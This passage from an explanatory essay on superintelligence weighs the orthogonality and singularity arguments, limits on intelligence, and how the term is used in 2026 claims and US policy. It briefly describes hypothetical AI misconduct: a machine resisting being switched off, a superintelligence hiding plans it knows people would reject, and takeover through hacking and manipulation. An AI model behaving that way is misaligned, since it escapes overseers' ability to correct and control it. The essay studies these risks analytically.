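- Premise 2: An agent can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: Such an AI would be an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more, because people usually explain superintelligence that way. In premise 2, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through, so they try using a single meaning throughout.

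If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 says that a mind with every human ability could have any goal. But people can reflect on their goals. Someone whose parents had raised her to count grains of sand might wonder whether this was a good way to spend her life, and stop. Defenders of premise 2 would have to explain why a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals in this way, or wouldn't, or would reach a new view and ignore it.

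Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Premise 1 then looks doubtful, because AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, has plenty of this intelligence but threatens nobody, since it considers only moves on the board. To be dangerous, it would have to resemble a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. On the standard view, a vastly improved AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can widen the frame that far would stop before considering whether winning matters.

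They say that highly capable instrumental AI could still cause great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Why a machine might reflect and not change

Häggström (2021) gives the fullest reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would need a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard so far is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

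A paperclip maximiser might still change its goal in unusual cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts because this results in more paperclips.

He also splits Müller and Cannon's question about which thoughts a machine could have into whether it could consider a thought and whether it could conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It may likewise be able to consider "Killing all humans has negative utility" without believing it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the sentence is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If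 it means more suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone would cause suffering and carry on, because it has no goal that concerns suffering.

Häggström says moral reflection would reliably stop such a machine only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Kant thought that more rational beings would see more clearly what is right and be more motivated to do it, and Hume denied this. Häggström doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the matter as a probability. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that all three were true, and that this would remove the danger, would lower their estimate of the risk to 70% of what it was.

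Even then, acting on the moral truth might be bad for humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A superintelligence that discovered this and acted on it might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon accept that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

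Häggström's argument has a weakness that he partly admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximiser couldn't judge its goal by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that its final goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This is true by definition, and it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. It isn't obvious that people have one. If a machine's goals were as unsettled as ours, reflection might well change them, though not necessarily for the better.

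Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the two premises aren't enough. The argument also needs the claim that reflection might fail to give a superintelligence safe goals. But this is a weak claim, and the argument concludes only that there is a risk. To refute the argument, they would need to show that reflection reliably leads to good goals, and the fact that people sometimes revise their goals is far from enough to show this.

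### Better at ethics than we are

A mind that surpasses people in all domains of interest must, in one sense, surpass them in moral reasoning, which is surely one of those domains. It would notice inconsistencies that philosophers miss and foresee more of the consequences of an action. It could probably write a more persuasive book on ethics than any human has.

A superintelligence could understand people's values without sharing them. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) discusses proposals for a moral adviser, an AI system that would process information better than any human moral expert and work out what follows from its user's own values. Such a system could tell a vegetarian which medicines contain gelatine and help her decide whether to take them, without sharing her principles. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly what people would think of its plans if they understood them,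 and use this knowledge to hide the plans.

One could argue that being good at moral reflection includes being motivated by it, so a brilliant machine with a terrible goal would be worse than many people in at least one domain. Whether it still counted as a superintelligence would depend on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. But that affects only what we should call the machine, not how safe it is.

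### Limits on any intelligence

Premise 1 also includes the claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control, which is a claim about power. This doesn't follow from the definition, because what a machine can achieve depends on its circumstances as well as its ability. A superintelligence on a computer with no connection to the outside world and nobody to talk to could do very little.

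Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They list six kinds of limit that apply to any intelligence:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | A signal from Earth to Mars takes at least three minutes because nothing travels faster than light. |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate a drug's effects well enough, finding out what it does over twenty years takes twenty years. |
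| Physical manipulation | A perfect design for a dam still needs concrete, energy and months of construction. |
| Ignorance | Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin a forecast for a day several months away. |
| Complexity | There are about 4 × 10^30 round trips through 30 cities, and no known method quickly finds the shortest trip for every large set of cities. |
| Logic | No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. |

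The last two are less restrictive than they look. Limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions can do far better in practice. For example, a delivery firm can use a route that is short but not the shortest possible.

Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits rarely show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate of pre-industrial times. A rough calculation for the brain shows why. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Bostrom's higher estimate of the brain's computing power in 1998 was 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the minimum power would be:

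10^17 × 3 × 10^−21 = 0.0003 watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so this limit would allow a machine to do the same number of operations with a tiny fraction of the energy. It doesn't show that any person or machine could work out how to build one. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would cure ageing, or that it couldn't, needs an argument specific to ageing. Much depends on whether early signs in the blood reliably predict how long people will live, because trials might take a few years if they do and decades if they don't.

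The limits don't protect people much either. They apply to us too, and a machine doesn't have to be near them to defeat us. Chess programs can't calculate most positions through to the end of the game, yet they beat every human player.

### Which abilities the danger argument needs

A machine might not need to be good at everything to threaten humanity. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) divides Bostrom's argument about the danger of superintelligence into propositions. One is that a system sufficiently more intelligent than its rivals would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. Another is that an intelligence explosion would probably give a system this advantage. Benthall provisionally accepts the first. He considers the abilities that help a system increase its own intelligence both necessary and sufficient for an explosion. Bostrom's definition of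 superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains", therefore includes many that the argument doesn't need.

The argument is easier to test on particular tasks, because researchers know a lot about them but have no agreed measure of general intelligence. Benthall picks prediction, because improving at almost anything involves predicting it better. Hacking, for example, depends partly on predicting how a computer network will respond, and manipulation on predicting how people will. He argues that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself, though he admits that this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

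If he is right about the abilities, a machine that wrote bad poetry and couldn't comfort a patient might still set off an intelligence explosion, even though it wouldn't at first be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except AI research might meet the definition and never set one off. The breadth that the definition requires is therefore a poor guide to danger, but it still matters to someone who wants to know whether people would have any intellectual work left that they did best.

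A machine that was superb at designing AI systems but knew nothing about people or computer networks might start an intelligence explosion. It couldn't yet take control of anything, although it might build a successor that could. A machine that was far better than people at hacking could do enormous damage without an explosion, because it wouldn't need to improve itself first. Bostrom's list of abilities that would speed a machine's rise includes hacking, strategy and social manipulation as well as improving its own intelligence.

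Müller and Cannon can still object even though moral reflection isn't on that list, because strategy is, and they would say that a good strategist has to be able to reconsider her aims. Their example is a general who realises that she should lose a battle to win the war. That is a real skill, and a dangerous machine would probably need it. But the general gives up one aim for a larger one, and she can be very good at this without ever asking whether her side ought to win.

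## How the word is applied to present AI systems and in policy

By late 2026, some prominent people were saying that superintelligence already existed. On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He didn't name a model or give specific evidence, but he was answering a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, and a day earlier he had described a new proof of it as the work of superintelligence. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk's post that no car could yet drive itself everywhere.

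Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more limited claim at a conference in Abu Dhabi. According to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, he said that in most cases AI was not as smart as the best scientists at the start of 2026, but was now smarter. He gave no specific evidence either. Even if he is right, "most cases" falls short of the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition, and science is only part of intellectual work.

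### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language.

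Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim written at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can't confirm that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, so people have to check the wording and look for hidden assumptions. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its library of formal mathematics certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

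Before awarding a prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. But the formal checks are already strong evidence that the proof is correct.

It is harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

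The proof was therefore the joint work of a person and a machine, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it without Alpöge's choice of approach. Nobody had found a proof without Claude in 167 years, but people had tried less hard than that suggests, because many experts spent little time on a problem they could see no clear way to attack. Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI is what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. No such group ever worked on this problem, so we can't be sure that Claude and Alpöge did better than one would have.

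The proof is also almost useless as an explanation so far. Alpöge published no version for human readers because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic had used Claude within a week of the release to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is still a lot to read.

OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts drew a similar complaint. Dir.bg reports that the proofs seem technically correct but are often extremely hard to understand, and that well-known mathematicians accused the company of turning their profession into an unpaid checking service. So even within mathematics, whether AI outperforms people depends on the task. The best systems may now be better than anyone at finding new proofs, but a good lecturer is still better at explaining a proof so that other mathematicians can use the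 idea elsewhere.

### Driving, writing and reading a retina

LeCun's main example was "level 5" driving, which means driving in all conditions without human help. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

One could dismiss all this as physical skill, which several definitions leave out. For the robots that may be fair. But a computer has no trouble turning a steering wheel. Much of the difficulty in driving lies in recognising what is on the road and predicting what other people will do, and both are cognitive. The comparison is also with ordinary teenagers, so it is a more embarrassing failure than losing to the best human driver would be. (Taken literally, "all conditions" is too strict, since no human can drive safely in every blizzard.)

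The 20 hours matter more than the driving, because a system that needs far more practice than a person will be slow to pick up any skill for which there is little data, and that would affect many fields. The best reply is that software has to learn only once, because its makers can copy it to every other car. This is a good reply for driving, which hardly changes from year to year, but a weaker one for a new disease or a new kind of fraud, where someone has to learn quickly from a few cases.

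Excluding physical skill doesn't help with writing, which is a purely intellectual activity. Zvi's Thanksgiving newsletter calls AIs "remarkably bad" at it. This is one reader's taste, and others may disagree, but Zvi isn't a sceptic about AI in general. A week earlier, he wrote in *AI #195* that AI capabilities were "advancing scary fast".

At some other tasks, machines have outperformed everyone for years. *Human ≠ AGI*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists things narrow programs could already do that unaided people can't, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling from a photograph of a retina whether someone smokes. Few people would call the retina program a superintelligence, although it does something no doctor can do by eye.

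### What each definition makes of these results

The table applies the definitions from earlier sections to the systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Met? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 narrow AI, Morris and colleagues | Yes | One task is enough, and AlphaFold and the best chess programs qualify. |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | It must far surpass the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, including writing. |
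| Bostrom's 2014 definition | No, on any ordinary reading of "virtually all" | Writing, driving and learning from little practice are too important to count as minor exceptions. |
| Level 5 general AI, Morris and colleagues | No | Physical skill doesn't count, but writing and learning new skills do. |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No | A few mathematical problems might meet the standard, but the machine must be reliably better at virtually all tasks. |
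| "Human obsolescence", considered by Genewein and colleagues | No | Alpöge's choice of approach seems to have helped Claude. |
| Better than any one person on average over all possible problems, *Human ≠ AGI* | Yes, according to Yampolskiy, and perhaps for some years before 2020 | It depends entirely on how much each problem counts. |

People are most likely to dispute the conclusion that present AI systems don't meet Bostrom's definition. Someone who thinks that AI writing is already excellent and that driving is mostly physical has fewer exceptions to explain. But they would still need evidence about negotiation, teaching, management and many other kinds of work, and a proof in number theory provides little.

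Musk and LeCun can agree on all the results and still disagree about whether superintelligence is here. Musk seems to judge a system by the most impressive thing it has done, while LeCun seems to judge it by the easiest thing it can't do. LeCun doesn't dispute the proof in the replies El Cronista reports, and Musk could accept everything LeCun says about cars without withdrawing his post.

Musk's standard is too loose, because if one feat beyond all humans is enough, chess programs were superintelligent long ago. LeCun's may be too strict, since a critic can always find another failure, and a machine that cured most diseases but couldn't tie shoelaces would never qualify. Bostrom's definition is closer to LeCun's because it requires breadth, but it includes the word "virtually", so a machine that couldn't tie shoelaces could still qualify.

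They may also disagree about who gets the credit. Someone who considers the proof Claude's work will see a machine that outdid every mathematician in history, while someone who gives more weight to Alpöge's part will see a mathematician with an extraordinary tool. More test scores won't settle this unless somebody tests the machine and the mathematician separately.

Asking each person which new result would change their mind is a good way to find out what such a dispute is about. If level 5 cars went on sale next month, LeCun would lose his best example, but he might reasonably cite robots instead. If only a general failure would make Musk withdraw his claim, he is probably using the word for systems that do astonishing things, whatever their weaknesses. That is a possible use of the word, but it differs from Bostrom's.

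### What averaging does

Yampolskiy argues that one person can learn only a small share of all skills and people can't easily transfer skills to one another, so no one has every human skill. Programs can be combined, so he expects a combination of the AI programs of 2020 to beat any person on average across all possible problems, though it might not beat humanity as a whole, taken as one agent.

This last qualification is more important than it sounds. Suppose there are 100 domains, scored from 0 to 10. Each person scores 9 in two of them and 0 in the rest, and every domain has somebody who is good at it. A machine scores 3 in all of them. (These figures, and those in the next example, are invented.)

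- Each person's average: (2 × 9) / 100 = 0.18
- The machine's average: 3
- The average if the best person takes each domain: 9

The machine's average is more than sixteen times that of any person, but in every domain somebody beats it easily. Anyone who needed a surgeon or a translator would choose the right human instead. Good's definition avoids this result because his machine must surpass each person at what that person does well.

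Including "all possible problems" makes the average still less informative. Suppose people care about ten of a hundred domains, and the other ninety are things like reading passwords from typing sounds. A versatile person who scores 8 in each of the ten and 0 in the rest averages 0.8. A machine that scores 4 in each of the ten and 1 in the rest averages 1.3, though it is half as good as the person at everything people want done. Most possible tasks are strange, so a longer list would increase the machine's lead.

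Yampolskiy also needs a way to weight the problems. If they all count equally, the "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that all methods get the same score. He says the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that can choose among many algorithms, but the procedure for choosing is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies. Legg and Hutter's weights would avoid equal scores, but they would give specialised programs low ones.

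His argument is still useful against the view that a high average is enough for superintelligence. By that test, superintelligence arrived almost unnoticed before 2020.

Researchers' indexes for comparing AI models have a milder form of the same problem. Each index combines many tests into one number, and the tests differ between indexes. According to Zvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 but was three points behind it on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The difference is small, and both indexes are reasonable ways to compare models with each other. Neither can show that a model is better than people at virtually everything, because a model can get a high total despite a serious weakness.

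Yampolskiy defines AGI as an agent that can learn anything any agent could learn. No agent could be more general than that, so he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that the debate over how quickly one will follow the other is settled in favour of an immediate jump. But the question of speed remains, because a machine with merely human abilities isn't AGI on his definitions, and engineers might still need a month or fifty years to get from there to his AGI.

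### A proposed ban and two company slogans

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word in nearly Bostrom's sense. It describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and says that leading companies aim to build it within the coming decade. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The case for a ban would be much the same if the companies were aiming for 2060.

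However, a law based on this wording could miss some dangerous systems. A system that was far better than people at hacking and designing AI, but wrote badly and couldn't drive, would not outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It could still be very dangerous, so the people most worried about superintelligence have a reason to want a ban that also covers some systems that aren't superintelligent. They could answer that companies are unlikely to reach superintelligence without building such systems first, so a ban on developing superintelligence would in practice stop work on these systems too, though that depends on how regulators interpret "developing".

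Mark Zuckerberg used the phrase "personal superintelligence" in an open letter of July 2025 about Meta's plans. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. The letter presents the thesis as an ambition, with a hint of an intelligence explosion, but doesn't define superintelligence. The word "personal" describes who would direct the system rather than how able it would be. The uses he described were helping people to reach their goals, make things and be better friends, often through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. A machine well below superintelligence could do all of this.

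Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, set out the company's version, "humanist superintelligence", in a November 2025 essay. He wanted very advanced systems that always serve people, stay within limits and tend to specialise in particular problems. He rejected the idea of an unbounded machine with a high degree of autonomy. One of his examples was a "medical superintelligence" that would diagnose illness at expert level.

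Suleyman keeps the idea of very high ability but gives up much of the breadth. A machine that was better than every doctor at diagnosis but not much use for anything else would be a narrow superhuman system in the terms used here. He has a serious reason to prefer specialised machines, which have fewer ways to escape control, and he may well be right. But Microsoft could then succeed completely at building humanist superintelligence without showing that the thesis is true. Zvi uses the word in a similarly narrow way when he writes that "superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of all remote work" might arrive within a year. The "or even" shows that he means something less than general superiority.

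### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order's opening section says that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they "increasingly represent" a new era.

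Section 3 of the order, however, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition doesn't mention human performance. A program that recommends films would very likely qualify, and so would a weak chess program.

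The order's definition therefore omits the thesis. Superintelligence in the order's sense has existed for decades, so nobody could reasonably doubt that it is possible. If the 2025 statement used the word this way, the ban it calls for would cover software that recommends films. The definition might even exclude some superintelligences in Bostrom's sense, because a machine that chose all its own objectives would arguably not be working on "human-defined" ones.

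Trump's stated reasons were mostly about the word "artificial," not about whether the technology surpasses people. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that the word made the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image.

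The legal effect is small for now. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies the law covers. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old words, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, has said it is updating its communications. Use of "super intelligence" in US government documents will increase suddenly after September 2026, but the increase will not be evidence of what officials believe machines can do.

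The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the same day, also concerns present systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year. They also promised controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures would be worth taking even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

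The new usage may spread beyond the government. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also reports that Musk corrected himself at a White House event to say "SI" instead of "AI". But he must have meant something stronger in his post about the arrival of superintelligence, since in the order's sense there was nothing new to announce.

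The order also required Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to send him a proposed legal definition within 60 days, by about 28 November. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

The proposed definition has to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, which include amplifying human ingenuity and making new discoveries possible in science and medicine. A definition could cover all of that without requiring a machine to be better than people at anything, since a microscope makes new discoveries possible too. Kratsios could add a requirement that the system surpass humans, but then most of what agencies now call "SI" would no longer qualify. Whatever he proposes, only Congress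 can change the statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's opponents, the Democrats, won majorities in both houses in November.

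## Whether machines far beyond human ability are possible

No system yet greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, so the claim that one could exist needs an argument. The best-known one is in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), which turns Good's short passage about machines that design better machines into numbered premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false.

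He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will create AI "before long", absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after", absent defeaters.
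3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow "soon after", again absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist "before too long", absent defeaters.

The gap between a person and a mouse is wider than Bostrom's definition requires. A machine ten times better than the best person at every kind of intellectual work would greatly exceed people, even if people could still follow most of what it did. So superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could be possible even if premise 3 is false.

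### The argument without its time words

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is roughly the sum of the three periods.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, since people or the machines themselves might not want to create such systems, or might prevent others from doing so. Chalmers considers motives the likelier obstacle. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with him, that the US military would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

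The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he complained that with such an open list of exceptions it amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". The published paper avoids this. If a war destroys every laboratory, that is a defeater and the argument survives. But if nothing except a living brain could ever think, nobody had the capacity in the first place, and premise 1 is simply false. (Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of this line.)

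Without the time words, the argument is shorter:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.
4. So absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

This argument is as valid as the original. Its conclusion no longer indicates whether AI++ would arrive in 200 years or 20,000, and it leaves open whether people will build it at all. But it does imply that people, or machines descended from their work, have the capacity to produce AI++. Nobody can produce something impossible, so the undated thesis follows.

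The premises are also easier to defend without dates. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex to simulate soon. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his paper. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these were all "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even if the simulation took five thousand years to achieve, that would refute only the dated premise.

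In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz says that the argument proves both too much and too little. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz's reasoning starts from Bostrom's idea that if superintelligences are likely to arise, they will probably run enormous numbers of simulated worlds. Most beings like us would then live in simulations, and we probably do too. In that case, a superintelligence already exists and created us. Prinz thinks it will probably destroy us before we can build a rival, and this is the defeater he expects.

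Chalmers answers that a superintelligence would leave most of its simulations unwatched, perhaps running millions overnight to collect statistics in the morning, and could make them safe enough to ignore. He adds that he claimed only that AI++ will come absent defeaters, and the destruction of humanity is one. Since Prinz's story includes a superintelligence, it gives us reason to doubt that we will ever build one, but not to think that superintelligence is impossible.

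### Whether a machine could match a person

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and that people will be able to emulate it. Emulating it means simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour for this purpose, so an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI.

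The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer could do this. His argument, which develops one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets it out in steps. It is about claims that some computation will or won't ever stop. For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Whoever claims that this program runs forever is claiming that no such number exists, which nobody has proved. In outline, the argument is:

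1. Suppose that a program M produces exactly those claims of this kind that an ideal mathematician could prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true claim of this kind, G, that M never produces.
3. If the mathematician can see that M never produces a false claim, she can also see that G is true.
4. So she can prove something that M can't produce, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. A program that captured everything a mathematician can do might be billions of lines long, and she might have no way of checking that it never goes wrong. She would then know only that if M is reliable, G is true, and a program can derive that too.

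Chalmers thinks Penrose's argument fails, but his own argument doesn't depend on that. Penrose believes that the brain gets its extra power from quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. These processes are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them. The device would be artificial, which is all premise 1 requires, even though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer. Even if Penrose's limit is real, computers could still do a great deal of mathematics. For example, mathematicians used computers to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to tell neighbouring regions apart on any flat map, and a program has since checked the whole proof.

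The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability theory that computers limited to what a Turing machine can do can never create machines of a higher computational class, and so can never create AI++. Chalmers replied that computational class is a very poor guide to intelligence. If human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein's intelligence was near the maximum possible within that class.

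Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object on other grounds. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lists them among those who doubt that machines will acquire general intelligence at all. In a 2022 book, they argue that the brain is a kind of complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to run on a computer, so a machine equal to a human is impossible. If they are right, the thesis is false for anything that runs on a computer.

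But an emulation could fail to predict what a particular person will say and still say something that an intelligent person might. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris six months from now, yet it produces storms that behave like real ones. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that small errors in a simulated brain might add up to gibberish instead of a different sensible thought. That is possible, and nobody will know until someone tries. Their conclusion also has to hold for machines that don't copy the brain. The best chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster without modeling a grandmaster's neurons.

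Chalmers's other support for premise 1 is evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve. Even if it appeared on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone wondering how easily it evolves would live on such a planet, so its appearance on ours is little evidence that it evolves easily. They also noted that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately, which is some evidence that it isn't so hard. Chalmers took the worry about luck seriously enough to give evolution a secondary role in his argument.

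The luck matters less for the undated thesis. It affects how long a blind search might take, but human brains exist, however they came about, so matter can certainly be arranged to think as well as people do. Anyone who denies that engineers could ever make another such arrangement has to say what would prevent it. One possible answer is a nonphysical mind that acts on the brain. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, sees little evidence for such a mind, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

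### Whether people are near the top

Premise 2 is that machines won't stop at the human level. Chalmers argues that people will produce AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a method of producing human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because once an emulation is accurate, more accuracy won't make it cleverer. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since engineers can improve the program, the learning procedure or the selection. If emulation came first, thousands of fast emulated researchers could look for one of these other methods.

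This fails if human ability lies near a ceiling. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says that all the humans who have ever lived, about a hundred billion, fill only "the tiniest corner of this space of possible minds". That is probably true, but it doesn't show that more intelligent minds are possible, because the rest of the space might contain mostly minds that are different from ours or worse.

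Particular abilities provide better evidence. Chess programs showed that the best humans were well below the ceiling in chess, and AlphaFold showed the same for predicting the shapes of proteins. People can hold only a few items in working memory, and their neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. These limits probably hold us back in medicine and engineering. In some other domains, it is more plausible that the best humans are near the ceiling. Perhaps the people best at comforting the bereaved already do so about as well as anyone could. But ceilings rule out superintelligence only if they are just above the best humans in many important domains, and nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

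The writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, calls the idea that minds can be ranked on a ladder a myth, like the old ladder of evolution that put fish below reptiles and reptiles below people. He also says that nobody has evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. He is right about that, but machines could far exceed human ability even if intelligence has a limit, as long as that limit is well above the human level.

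### Machines that design better machines

Chalmers supports premise 3 by making Good's reasoning exact. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, which exceeds it by at least δ, AI₂ creates AI₃ in the same way, and the series continues until it reaches AI++. Each step relies on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

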